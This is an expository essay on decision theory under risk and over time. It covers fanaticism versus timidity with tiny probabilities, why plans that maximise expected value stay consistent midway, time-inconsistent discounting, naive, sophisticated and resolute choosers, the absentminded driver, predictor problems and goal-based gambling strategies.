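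In the discussion below the post, one commenter objects that an agent that always plays one more round will eventually lose everything. Another replies that the problem comes from having no time limit. With a limit of 100 rounds, an agent that values every dollar equally will still bet everything, will almost certainly lose, and will endorse its plan afterwards, because the rare success would have paid about $10³². This second commenter suspects that critics don't believe anyone values money that way.

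Bundling can make a gamble attractive to people who would refuse it on its own. In *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, Stefánsson considers an even chance of losing $100 or winning $200. A cautious person may turn it down, but 100 independent such gambles have an expected gain of $5,000 and only a 0.04% chance of an overall loss. Stefánsson applies this to a doctor whose treatment has an even chance of lowering a patient's wellbeing by 1 unit or raising it by 2. Giving it to 100 patients seems reasonable even for a fairly cautious doctor, if the results are independent.

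If the treatment either works for everyone or harms everyone, treating more patients doesn't reduce the risk. Total wellbeing still has an even chance of falling, and the loss would be 100 units instead of 1. Even when gambles are independent, the largest possible loss grows with the number of gambles. *Risk and Uncertainty*, an earlier essay by Samuelson, points out that 100 bets of $100 could cost $10,000. Losing that much is extraordinarily unlikely, but someone who is barely surviving might still refuse the whole series.

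In *Expected Utility Maximization*, Carlsmith and Balasubramanian describe a case in which repetition can't justify going by the average. One charity will certainly save one life. Another will give 1,000 people an old medicine that has a 1% chance of working against a new strain of their disease. The second saves ten lives on average, but if the medicine doesn't work, donors could support it again and again without saving anyone. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian favour the second charity and accept that they need an argument that doesn't depend on the long run.

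### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that any rule that takes good risks but stops before the chance of success becomes tiny has an unwelcome consequence. They imagine someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 99.9%, then keeps offering exchanges that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

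Every exchange looks like an improvement, but the last ticket looks much worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that a theory for ranking prospects must have at least one of three features:

- It is reckless: for any sure payoff, however good, and any positive probability, however small, there is some finite payoff that is better to have with that probability than the sure one.
- It is timid: however strictly we define a slight drop in probability, there are cases in which no finite increase in the payoff, however large, makes up for such a drop.
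- It is non-transitive: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof has the same structure as the devil's offers. If a theory is not timid, a large enough increase in the payoff can always compensate for a slight drop in probability. A finite number of slight drops can lower the probability from certainty to any positive value, however small. If "better than" is transitive, the last prospect in the series is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

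Expected utility theory is reckless if utility has no upper limit and timid if it has one. Neither property determines how an agent bets in the 20-round game. The cautious Kelly bettor is reckless in this technical sense, because logarithmic utility has no upper limit. It would give up a sure doubling of its wealth for a 1% chance of multiplying it by slightly more than 2¹⁰⁰ and a 99% chance of keeping its original wealth. An agent that values every unit equally up to ten million and nothing beyond that is timid, yet it bets everything in all 20 rounds because the prize stays below its limit.

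Beckstead and Thomas find all three options unpalatable and mostly leave non-transitivity for others to examine. Someone who rejects transitivity could accept each of the devil's exchanges and still prefer the first ticket to the last.

Timidity can require rejecting an apparent improvement. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of triggering a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives. One change would make the mechanism save 10,000 lives, except that 1% of the times it is triggered, it would malfunction and save only 999. This seems clearly better. A second change raises the usual number to 100,000 and lowers the number after a malfunction to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the mechanism saves an astronomical number of lives with probability 9.9% and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory that ranks this below the original raffle must reject at least one of the changes, even though each change saves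 ten times as many lives when the mechanism works and at most one fewer when it malfunctions, and the mechanism is 99 times as likely to work as to malfunction.

If value has an upper limit, a person near it should also care more about trivial things than about enormous gains. Suppose a coin toss gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. An alternative gives 10⁸⁰ years on heads and one extra second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is close enough to the limit, the first option is better because the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra years. Even with a limit, some long shots can still take priority. In a near-perfect society, a benefit for everyone may count for less than a small benefit that a few people receive only if an improbable conspiracy theory about the past is true, because total value is far below the limit only if the theory is true.

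Recklessness has problems as well. It conflicts with plausible principles about when one prospect is better than another, as the St Petersburg game (a gamble with infinite expected value) illustrates. With weak further assumptions, it also leads to preferring any chance of an infinite payoff over any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who could create a finite utopia but instead spend nearly all their resources on research into infinite payoffs, even as they become more certain that the research will fail.

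### The case for accepting long shots

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2020) argues that we should accept recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. His main example is a choice between two charities to which one could give $2,000. One would save one person from malaria. The other would fund speculative physics with a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. He shares the intuition that the first is better but thinks the alternatives to fanaticism are worse.

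He also gives reasons to distrust the intuition. In the studies he cites, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than a safe one, and jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate was one in 100 as when it was one in a million. People who treat 1% as zero are poor judges of much smaller probabilities. This weakens the objection to long shots but isn't an argument for them.

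Wilkinson's first positive argument is a series of exchanges like the devil's. He admits it may not persuade someone who finds fanaticism harder to believe than the claim that a slight drop in probability can always be compensated.

His next argument starts from a principle he calls scale independence: if one prospect is at least as good as another, this remains true when we multiply all the values in both by the same positive number. If fanaticism is false, there is some sure value v and some small probability such that no prize with that probability is better than v. Suppose a large enough prize with that probability is better than some smaller sure value. We can then multiply both options until the smaller value reaches v, and the prize is no longer better, which violates scale independence. Suppose instead that no prize with that probability is better than any positive sure value, however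 small. Then somewhere between that probability and certainty there must be two almost identical probabilities such that an astronomical prize at the lower one is no better than a trivial prize at the higher one.

An upper limit on utility leads to the first of these results. Suppose utility equals the number of lives saved up to 1,000 and stays constant after that. A 60% chance of saving two lives is then better than saving one for certain, since its expected utility is 1.2 rather than 1. But a 60% chance of saving 2,000 lives is worse than saving 1,000 for certain, since its expected utility is 600 rather than 1,000. Wilkinson finds this implausible because an additional life is worth as much however many others there are. A defender of the limit can agree and still hold that larger stakes justify more caution. Wilkinson's argument has less force against that position because it is a view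 about risk, not about the value of lives.

He adds that those who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on their beliefs about remote or past events that they can't affect, sometimes when they know that learning the truth about those events would change their verdict.

Carlsmith and Balasubramanian build long shots from ordinary gambles. Many people would prefer an even chance of saving five lives to saving one for certain, and an even chance of saving 15 to saving five for certain. Someone who takes the first gamble and, if it succeeds, the second has a 25% chance of saving 15 lives. Further steps lead to a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The all-in bettor reasons the same way, accepting each gamble as it comes. An opponent can reply that a gamble may be worth taking once someone reaches it without being worth planning for from the start.

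Their other main argument doesn't need a sequence. A pirate captain offers to save one randomly chosen person out of 1,000 castaways, or to save all of them if a particular ball is drawn from an urn of 100. Under the second offer, each person has a 1% chance of rescue. The captain could instead assign ten people to each ball and save those whose ball is drawn. Everyone's chance is still 1%, so none of them has a reason to object to the change, but the captain now always saves exactly ten people, which is clearly better than saving one. If the two ways of using the urn are equally good, then a 1% chance of saving everyone is also better than saving one person for certain.

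The argument depends on that "if", because someone who cares about the possible total number of rescues as well as each person's chance can prefer ten certain rescues to a 1% chance of 1,000. The argument also doesn't obviously apply to one person's money, because the last of a gambler's 1,048,576 units may be worth much less to the gambler than the first, whereas the castaways' lives count equally.

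Beckstead and Thomas raise a further difficulty for people who are unsure which theory of value is right. Suppose such a person maximises expected utility across the theories they take seriously, and prefers one option to another whenever all those theories rank it at least as high and one ranks it higher. If any of these theories is reckless, the person's preferences must be reckless too, however little confidence they have in that theory. Beckstead and Thomas allow that this may be a reason not to handle moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility. One alternative they mention is to follow the theory the person finds most credible, which can be timid.

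## When does a plan chosen in advance stay best midway?

In Carlsmith and Balasubramanian's chain of life-saving gambles, an agent that maximises expected value can't accept each gamble as it comes but refuse to plan on taking the whole chain. Planning to take two gambles differs from planning to stop after one only if the first gamble succeeds. If the agent would then prefer to take the second, planning to take both is also better in advance.

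### The result and its proof

The same reasoning applies to any plan. Suppose an agent carries out the first part of a plan and then makes one of several possible observations, such as a win or a loss. Let P(o) be the probability of observation o, and let V(c | o) be the expected total value, given o, if the agent follows continuation c from there. If the plan prescribes continuation c(o) after each observation o, its expected value is

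V(plan) = Σ P(o) × V(c(o) | o)

Now suppose that after some observation o\*, which has a positive probability, another continuation c′ would be better than the plan's own. We can write a new plan that follows c′ after o\* and otherwise agrees with the old one. All the other terms in the sum stay the same, so

V(new plan) − V(old plan) = P(o\*) × [V(c′ | o\*) − V(c(o\*) | o\*)]

Both factors on the right are positive, so the new plan is better than the old one. A plan with the highest expected value therefore never includes a worse continuation from a point it might reach.

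In the three-round example, suppose the agent plans to make two favourable bets and then keep its wealth, which gives an expected final wealth of 1.44. After a first win it holds 2 units. Its plan is now worth 2.4, while betting twice more is worth 2.88, a difference of 0.48. The agent has a 60% chance of winning the first bet, so planning to bet twice more after a win adds 0.288 to the plan's value at the outset. This raises it from 1.44 to 1.728, the value of making three favourable bets.

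The proof doesn't cover choice points that a plan never reaches. A plan to make three favourable bets could include a foolish instruction about what to do after winning a long shot without changing its expected value, because the agent never takes a long shot. Working backwards from the end of the tree also removes such instructions, since it picks the best option at every choice point.

The mathematician Richard Bellman stated the idea behind this method in the 1950s as the principle of optimality: whatever the first decision and its result, the rest of an optimal plan must be optimal from the position the agent has reached. If h is the history so far, a is an act and o is the observation that follows, then

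V(h) = max over a of Σ P(o | h, a) × V(h, a, o)

and at the end of a history V is simply its total value. The principle saves a great deal of work. With 20 rounds and three options in each, there are about 3.5 billion plans that don't randomise. An agent that works backwards has to evaluate only 60 options, because the best choice in a round doesn't depend on how much wealth it holds.

The blog post *Why you must maximize expected utility* uses similar reasoning to defend the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, a preference between two gambles stays the same if we mix each of them, in the same proportion, with a third. In the post's example, someone bets in advance on a fair coin. A correct bet on heads pays $10,000, a correct bet on tails pays $100, and a wrong bet pays $1. There is a 3% chance that the organiser will be called away and cancel the game. If the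 game goes ahead, heads is the better bet, and if it doesn't, the choice makes no difference. The bet also has no influence on whether the organiser leaves. So heads is better overall, whatever the consolation prize for a cancelled game is worth. This argument isn't available under rules that violate independence.

### What the proof assumes

The proof relies on five conditions:

- The agent's values stay the same.
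- The agent updates its probabilities by conditionalisation.
- The expected values are finite.
- The agent can change what it does after one observation without changing what it does after the others.
- The probability of each observation doesn't depend on what the agent would do after it.

The third condition matters because, if one branch has infinite expected value, improving another branch by a finite amount leaves the total infinite.

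An agent that conditionalises evaluates its plan midway using the same conditional probabilities as in advance. Suppose an agent initially gives each favourable bet a 60% chance of winning, whatever has happened before. After winning the first bet, it feels that a loss is due and lowers the chance of another win to 45%. It now expects the next bet to multiply its stake by only 0.9, so it keeps its 2 units for the rest of the game. By its original probabilities, this behaviour is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 units at the outset instead of 1.728. The win gave the agent no reason to change its mind, because it had already considered what it should believe after winning.

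### When values change with the passage of time

The economist Robert Strotz studied the first condition in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He imagines someone who chooses the best schedule for consuming a fixed stock of goods, and asks whether they will keep to it if they are free to reconsider it later and everything turns out as they expected. He concludes that they generally won't if they give less weight to pleasures further in the future.

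Strotz distinguishes two reasons for giving a future date a particular weight. Someone may care especially about drinking champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday, and that weight stays the same as the day approaches. But if they care less about the day because it is months away, its weight will rise as it gets closer, which can lead them to change their plans.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give a common example. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but when the 30 days have passed, they would rather have $100 immediately than $110 the next day. Hyperbolic discounting, which economists often use to model such behaviour, produces this reversal. It multiplies the value of a reward by

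1 / (1 + κ × delay)

where a larger κ means greater impatience. If κ is 0.2 per day and the person values money in proportion to its amount, the two payments have the following values.

| Day of evaluation | $100 on day 30 | $110 on day 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.3 | 15.3 |
| 25 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 100 | 91.7 |

On day 0, the extra day's wait reduces the weight by less than 3%, from 1/7 to 1/7.2, and the extra $10 more than makes up for it. On day 30, the same wait reduces the weight by a sixth, and the extra $10 is no longer enough. The person changes their mind after day 25, although they have learned nothing about either payment since day 0.

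Exponential discounting multiplies the value of a reward by γ for each day of delay, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. On day 0, a payment of 100 due on day 30 is worth 100γ³⁰, and a payment of 110 due on day 31 is worth 110γ³¹. On day 30, they are worth 100 and 110γ. In both cases, the later payment is better if γ is more than 10/11 and worse if it is less. An exponential discounter therefore makes the same choice on every day, whatever the value of γ.

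Exponential discounting is the only way of discounting by delay that keeps the relative weight of any two days fixed as time passes. Let w(d) be the weight of a reward that is d days away. Today, tomorrow's weight relative to today's is w(1)/w(0). Yesterday, the same two days had a relative weight of w(2)/w(1), and the day before that it was w(3)/w(2). The person never changes their mind about trading one of these days against the other only if all these ratios are equal. Calling the common ratio γ and setting w(0) to 1 gives w(d) = γᵈ. Strotz calls this the "harmony case".

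### The general condition on discounting

Lattimore and Hutter allow the weights to depend on the agent's age as well as on the delay. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent gives at time k to a reward at time t. They prove that the agent never changes its plans, whatever environment it is in, if and only if for each k there is a number α(k) such that

d(k, t) = α(k) × d(1, t) for all t ≥ k

In other words, the later weights must be a rescaling of the original ones.

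If the condition holds, the agent at time k multiplies the value of every continuation by the same positive number, so their ranking stays the same. If it fails, the relative weight of at least one pair of dates has changed. We can then offer the agent a choice between a reward on one date and a reward on the other, with amounts set so that the first is better under the original weights and the second is better under the new ones.

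Adding up value without discounting, as in the three-round example, satisfies the condition because all the weights are 1. So does giving equal weight to every reward up to a fixed date and none to later rewards. The weights don't have to be exponential if they depend on the calendar date instead of the delay. For example, an agent could always give a reward at time t the weight 1/t². A reward at time 11 would then get 83% of the weight of one at time 10, while a reward at time 101 would get 98% of the weight of one at time 100. Such an agent becomes more patient as it gets older without changing its plans. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) recommends a consistent discount function under which the agent also looks further ahead as time passes.

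An agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead can do very badly. Suppose it cares equally about the current step and the next one and not at all about later steps. At each step it can collect a prize or wait, and the prize grows from 1/2 to 2/3, then to 3/4, and so on. The agent waits because it intends to collect the larger prize at the next step. But then the prize after that is larger still, so it waits again and never collects anything. Lattimore and Hutter observe that game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth, but they think this rarely causes serious trouble because most games don't have rewards like these. They also prove that small departures from the condition, such as rounding errors, can cause only small losses, as judged by the agent's original weights.

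### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

People whose values will change can choose a plan in three ways. A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now, assumes they will follow it, and does the same at the next choice. A sophisticated chooser predicts what they will do later and picks the best plan they will actually carry out. A resolute chooser picks the plan that looks best at the outset and follows it even if they later prefer something else. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*.

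We can tell them apart in the example by adding an offer on day 0. The person can sign a binding contract to wait until day 31, with a $5 fee deducted from the payment. They would then receive $105, which is worth 105/7.2 = 14.6 to them on day 0. This is more than the 14.3 from receiving $100 on day 30 but less than the 15.3 from receiving $110 on day 31.

- The naive chooser refuses the contract, because they expect to wait for the $110 anyway. On day 30 they take the $100.
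- The sophisticated chooser foresees this, signs the contract and receives $105.
- The resolute chooser refuses the contract, waits and receives $110.

On day 30, the sophisticated chooser will wish they had not signed. Strotz expects this regret, since without it there would have been no point in signing. He calls the strategy precommitment. His examples are savings clubs that pay little interest and his own decision to have his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine. He thinks people would precommit more often if they were less uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities. That uncertainty makes it valuable to keep options open.

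When no contract is available, sophisticated choosers can only choose among plans that their later selves will carry out. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can take an immediate reward that it values at 8, or wait and choose later between two continuations, which it now values at 9 and 5. By then its weights will have changed, and it will prefer the continuation it now values at 5. A naive agent passes up the 8 in the hope of getting 9 and ends up with 5. A sophisticated agent works backwards from the later choice and takes the 8, while a resolute agent waits, sticks to its plan and gets the 9.

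Sophisticated choice can also fail to settle what an agent should do. In the case of the growing prize, a sophisticated agent could expect to collect at every odd step or at every even step. Either expectation would prove correct, because the agent prefers to wait if it would collect at the next step, and to collect now if it wouldn't. But at the first step, the odd pattern is worth 1/2 and the even pattern 2/3. Lattimore and Hutter think agents should use consistent weights partly to avoid this problem.

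In both examples, resolute choosers do best by their original values. But an agent can enforce only its first decision, and someone has to carry out the rest of the plan later. Strotz denies that it is rational to follow a plan just because it used to look best. A defender of resolute choice can answer that, in the money example, on each of the first 25 days the person wanted to wait. The person on day 30 can reply that they are the one who has to do the waiting. Strotz compares the problem to weighing the interests of different people and writes that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". If so, doing better by the original values doesn't show that those values should prevail.

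For an agent that satisfies all five conditions, the three approaches lead to equally good results. The naive chooser's plan stays best, the sophisticated chooser foresees no change of mind, and the resolute chooser is never tempted to abandon the plan.

### The absentminded driver

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published a case in 1997 in which an agent can't change one branch alone. An absentminded driver is on a motorway with two exits that look the same. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. When she comes to an exit, she can't remember whether she has already passed one, so any rule she adopts will apply at both.

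Suppose she can't choose at random. A plan to leave would take her off at the first exit, which is worth 0, so her best plan is to drive past both exits, which is worth 1. But when she reaches an exit while following this plan, it seems equally likely to be either one, so leaving now appears to be worth 2 on average. If she acts on this, she will leave at the first exit and get 0. Her calculation includes the payoff from passing the first exit and leaving at the second, which she can't plan to do.

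If she can choose at random and drives on with probability p at each exit, her plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

Her expected payoff is highest when p is 2/3, which gives 4/3. With this plan she reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so three-fifths of the exits she reaches are first exits. If she uses 3/5 as the probability that she is at the first exit, and takes her behaviour at the other exit as given, leaving now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Driving on is worth 2 at the first exit and 1 at the second, so its expected value is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Since the two are equal, she has no reason to depart from her plan. The inconsistency returns if she thinks she can choose a new p for both this exit and any later one, because she would then lower it to 1/3.

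Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, argues for a test that rules out this second kind of revision. Under the test, someone considering a departure from a plan may change their later behaviour only in situations the plan could not lead to. He proves that every optimal strategy passes, and that the test is equivalent to ordinary dynamic consistency for agents who remember everything. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* likewise concludes that the driver's apparent reason to abandon her strategy poses no serious problem.

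In *The Absentminded Driver*, Schwarz (2008) attributes the paradox to the probabilities instead. He connects the case with the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which someone is woken once or twice depending on a coin toss, with no memory of any earlier waking. "Thirders" think that on waking she should assign probability one third to the outcome with one waking, while "halfers" think its probability should remain one half. The figure of three in five comes from counting as thirders do. Halfers would leave the probabilities of the driver's complete histories unchanged, since every trip includes at least one exit. Schwarz argues that halfers therefore face no paradox.

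### When someone predicts the choice

The last condition fails if someone can predict what the agent will do and acts on the prediction. Suppose a lender with perfect foresight offers 100 units only to people who will later repay 110. A borrower who can turn the loan into 150 units ends up with 40 if they plan to repay. If they plan not to, they get no loan and end up with nothing. But once they have the 150 units, they would do better to keep everything. Replacing "repay" with "keep" in the plan raises the value of the branch with the loan from 40 to 150, but it also lowers the probability of that branch from 1 to 0, and the proof only works if this probability stays the same.

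A similar problem can affect reasoning about what you would prefer after learning something. In *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, Schwarz defends the principle that if you prefer A to B given every possible answer to some question, you should prefer A to B without knowing the answer. Arif Ahmed offers a counterexample. A soldier can buy armour or spend the money on drink, and armour would greatly improve his chance of surviving tomorrow's battle. Armour would seem unnecessary if a time traveller told him he would survive, and useless if she told him he would die. Yet he should clearly buy it while he doesn't know whether he will survive.

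Schwarz replies that a soldier who intends to go without armour and learns that he will die should suspect that armour would have saved him. He therefore can't be content with his decision to drink. The comparison also differs from the one in the coin bet with the absent organiser, because buying the armour changes the probability of each answer.

Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* also discusses a betting problem of Ahmed's. It is a variant of Newcomb's Problem, in which an agent takes either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one, which in this version is empty. A reliable predictor has put $100 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. After choosing, but before seeing what is inside, the agent must bet on whether the predictor was right. A bet that she was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet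 that she was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* examines a version in which the agent can also toss a coin to decide which boxes to take. The predictor can foresee the toss but not its outcome. The main plans have the following payoffs.

| Plan | $100 in the box | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet that she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet that she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
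| Both boxes, bet that she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet that she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |
| Coin, bet that she was wrong | $125 on average | $25 on average |

Schwarz assumes causal decision theory, which compares options while holding fixed whatever the agent can't influence, such as the contents of the box. Whatever the box contains, taking both boxes and betting that the predictor was wrong pays more than taking one box and betting that she was right. Taking one box and betting that she was wrong also always pays more than taking both and betting that she was right. So an agent choosing a whole plan in advance will never plan to bet that she was right.

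Most of the other plans stop looking best once the agent adopts them. If the agent intends to take both boxes, it should expect the opaque box to be empty, and then taking one would be better. If it intends to take one box and bet against the predictor, it should expect to find $100, and then taking both would be better. The only plan that still looks best after the agent chooses it is to toss the coin and bet against the predictor. The predictor can only guess the outcome of the toss, so this plan yields $75 on average.

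An agent that chooses one step at a time can do better. If it takes one box, it will be certain that the predictor foresaw this and will bet that she was right, which yields $125. Taking both boxes would also look best once chosen, but it yields only $25. Schwarz thinks that when several options are stable in this way, the agent should pick the best of them. In *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, Weirich (1986) judges a simpler case the same way. Each of two options is best if the predictor expected it, but the first then yields 2 and the second only 1, and he considers only the first rational. Under this rule, the agent takes one box and bets on the predictor, although the only plan it could rationally have chosen in advance was to do neither.

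The rule can also make an agent abandon a plan halfway. In another of Schwarz's cases, an agent can press one button and then a second. If the predictor expected it to press only the first, it gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 otherwise. If she expected anything else, it gets $10 for pressing both and nothing otherwise. In advance, pressing both is the only stable plan. Pressing only the first is unstable because an agent that intended to do so would expect $12 but realise that pressing neither would pay $15. Once the agent has pressed the first button, it can no longer press neither, so stopping there becomes stable. Stopping pays $12, so the agent leaves the second button alone. Schwarz proves that this can't happen if causal decision theory permits every stable option, because the continuation of a stable plan remains stable.

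A commenter on the post describes a harder case. The agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next one in the cycle. A reliable predictor has already predicted which box the agent will end up with. She left that box empty, put $100 in the next one and put a bill for $100 in the third. Whatever the agent expects to do, the next box is worth $100 more than the one it holds, so paying $60 to switch seems worthwhile. But the agent would have saved the fee by picking the next box in the first place. Schwarz replies that the agent should not switch if the predictor can't foresee how it will settle its indecision. If she can, he agrees that it should switch, and he finds the case worrying.

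Schwarz nevertheless denies that such conflicts show causal decision theory to be mistaken. At each step, the agent controls only its present choice and must treat its later choices like another person's. Two people in a Prisoners' Dilemma can likewise each make the best available choice, betraying the other, and both end up worse off than if neither had. In the lender's case, a borrower who would otherwise keep the money should welcome a way to bind themselves to repay. But in the version with the coin, Schwarz thinks the agent should refuse even a free way to bind its later choice, because using it would replace a certain $125 with an average of $75.

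## Does evaluating from the decision time onward remove the preference for long shots?

An agent that maximises expected total value and meets the conditions of the consistency proof has no reason to abandon its plan midway, but the plan may still depend on luck. In the three-round example, suppose the agent has won a favourable bet in the first round. It holds 2 units, has gained 1 unit of value, and has nine continuations to choose from for the last two rounds. It can rank them by maximax or by expected value, and it can score each one over the whole history or only from now on. The table shows which continuation ranks first in each case.

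| | Scored over the whole history | Scored from now on |
|---|---|---|
| Maximax | Two long shots (best total value 49) | Two long shots (best further gain 48) |
| Expected value | Two favourable bets (average total value 1.88) | Two favourable bets (average further gain 0.88) |

Changing the starting point lowers every score by 1 and leaves both choices as they were. Total value is the value already realised plus the value still to come, and the value already realised is the same for all nine continuations. If we call it c and write X for what is still to come, then

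max(c + X) = c + max X and E[c + X] = c + E[X]

Ranking continuations by their worst or median result works the same way. The argument holds only if value is additive, because otherwise the past may affect how much the future is worth.

Changing the rule leads an agent that uses expected value to refuse the long shots. Starting with 2 units, it would end with an average of 0.5 after two long shots and 2.88 after two favourable bets. But it still stakes everything twice and has a 64% chance of ending with nothing. If the long shot paid well enough, the agent would take that bet too, whether or not it counted its first win.

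### When a choice is evidence about the past

The past is the same for every option only if the agent can't infer anything about it from its own choice. Pollock discusses an example of Robert Stalnaker's in which smoking is pleasant and harmless, but some people carry a gene that makes them want to smoke and also gives them cancer. Suppose the pleasure is worth 1, cancer is worth −100, and everyone with the gene gets cancer. If 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have the gene, an agent that goes by these proportions expects −29 from smoking and −10 from abstaining.

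Pollock thinks this is the wrong calculation, because abstaining doesn't remove the gene. He imagines the world developing from its state at the time of the action, and gives each possible state the probability it had before the agent chose. If the agent had a 20% chance of carrying the gene before choosing, smoking is worth −19 and abstaining −20, so the agent should smoke.

Starting the evaluation at the decision time doesn't produce this answer, since the cancer still lies ahead. The starting point would matter if the gene had done all its harm before birth and carriers couldn't detect it. An agent that scored its whole history using the proportions among smokers and non-smokers would then abstain, because abstaining would be evidence of a better past, while an agent that scored only the future would smoke. With Pollock's probabilities, both would smoke.

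### Losing and betting again

In the original game, an agent following maximax usually gets only one try, because it goes broke at the first loss. Giving the agent a new unit each round shows how it behaves when it can replan. It can keep the unit or stake it on either gamble, and it sets any winnings aside. Over three rounds, the average total is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 units from long shots, 3 from keeping every unit, and 3 × 1.2 = 3.6 from favourable bets.

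Under maximax, the agent first takes the long shot because three wins would bring 15 units. After a loss, it considers only what can still happen. Two more long shots could bring 10 units and two favourable bets only 4, so it takes the long shot again. After a second loss, it does the same because one long shot could bring 5 units and one favourable bet only 2. An agent following this rule ends with nothing 72.9% of the time, compared with 6.4% for an agent that makes three favourable bets.

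Experience can't correct this preference for long shots. Suppose the agent doesn't know the odds at first, loses a thousand times, and reasonably concludes that the long shot wins once in a million tries. Maximax doesn't factor in that estimate. As long as a win is possible, it remains the best possible outcome, so the agent keeps betting.

Maximax has a kind of dynamic consistency here. The plan to take the long shot in every round is best in advance and remains best after any series of results. But maximax gives the same initial score of 15 to a plan that takes long shots until the first loss and then keeps every unit, since its best history contains no losses. After losing in the first round, the agent sees that this second plan can bring only 2 more units, and abandons it. Maximax counts an improvement only if it raises the value of a plan's best history, whereas under expected value,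 improving what a plan does after any possible result improves the whole plan. So at least one of the plans that maximax initially ranks best will remain best after every series of results, though others may not. In this game, the plan that does has the lowest average of all.

### When only a goal counts

An agent that maximises expected value rejects the unfavourable long shot in these examples because each unit is worth as much as the last. If value instead depends on reaching a goal, such an agent may choose long shots that lose money on average.

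*Goal problems in gambling theory* (Hill 1999) describes a game called red-and-black. A gambler can stake any whole number of dollars up to their current fortune, and they win the same amount with probability p and otherwise lose the stake. They want to reach a certain sum, and falling just short of it is worth no more than going broke. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage, whose 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must* founded this branch of mathematics, showed that if p is one half or less, the gambler can do no better than bold play, which means staking everything, or just enough to reach the goal if that is less. If p is more than one half, timid play, which means betting $1 at a time, is best.

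A gambler has $125, needs $1,000 and has a 45% chance of winning each bet. With bold play, they bet everything each time and reach the goal if they win three times in a row, which has a probability of 9.1%. This leaves them with $91 on average, less than they started with. With timid play, where each bet is $1, their chance of reaching the goal is only about 10⁻⁷⁶. Hill explains that over many small bets, the gambler's fortune almost certainly follows its average drift, which is ruinous if the drift is downward. If the chance of winning each bet is 55% instead, timid play succeeds almost every time and bold play only 16.6% of the time.

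The gambler who wins the first bet and holds $250 should play boldly again. This advice doesn't depend on counting past wins or ignoring probabilities. It may be good advice for someone who will lose their home tomorrow unless they can pay $1,000. An agent that adopts a goal like reaching $1,000 without good reason will take the same risks.

### What the later starting point achieves

Evaluating from the decision time onward keeps an agent's figures up to date because it drops histories that can no longer happen. After the first favourable bet wins, the agent's place in the game is worth 2.88 units, up from 1.728. If someone offers to buy it for 2.5 units, an agent that relies on the old figure will sell it for less than it is worth.

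Evaluating from the decision time onward also stops the agent from crediting a plan with luck it has already had. Suppose the agent took the long shot in the first round and won, so it holds 5 units. If it takes two more long shots, it will end with 1.25 units on average. The plan to take three long shots looks profitable because it gains an average of 0.25 units over the whole history, but continuing with it from this point loses an average of 3.75 units.

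An agent that compares all nine continuations will avoid this mistake even if it scores whole histories, because keeping its wealth gives a total of 4 and two favourable bets give an average of 6.2. An agent that only checks whether its present plan has a positive score could make it. Investors do something similar if they keep a fund because it is still worth more than they paid.

### Putting off the prize for ever

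These games all end after a known number of rounds. When there is no last round, an agent can choose the better option at every stage and end up with the worst result. Suppose it can stop at any stage n and collect n/(n + 1), but gets nothing if it never stops.

Lattimore and Hutter used the same prizes to defeat an agent that cared only about the current step and the next. The agent here cares equally about all stages, its values never change, and no chance is involved. At each stage it sees that stopping one stage later would earn a larger prize, so it keeps waiting and never collects anything.

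No plan is best in this problem, because for every stage there is a later one that pays more. The agent also can't work backwards, because there is no last stage to start from. A deadline would solve the problem: if the game ended at stage 100, the agent would stop there and collect 100/101. Discounting would also solve it. If the agent discounts by 10% per stage, the prizes at the first four stages are worth 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.5832 to it at the outset, and later prizes are worth less. It therefore plans to stop at the third stage, and it still prefers to stop when it gets there.

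A single choice can lack a best option for the same reason. In one of Hill's examples, a gambler can choose any probability of success below 1, so whichever one they choose, they could have chosen a higher one.

Another of his examples shows how a series of better and better plans can approach a worthless one. A gambler wants to reach a goal infinitely often. For each whole number n, there is a gamble that reaches the goal with probability 1/2ⁿ, ends the game with probability 1/3ⁿ, and otherwise changes nothing. Each time the gambler reaches the goal, he returns to the start and can gamble again.

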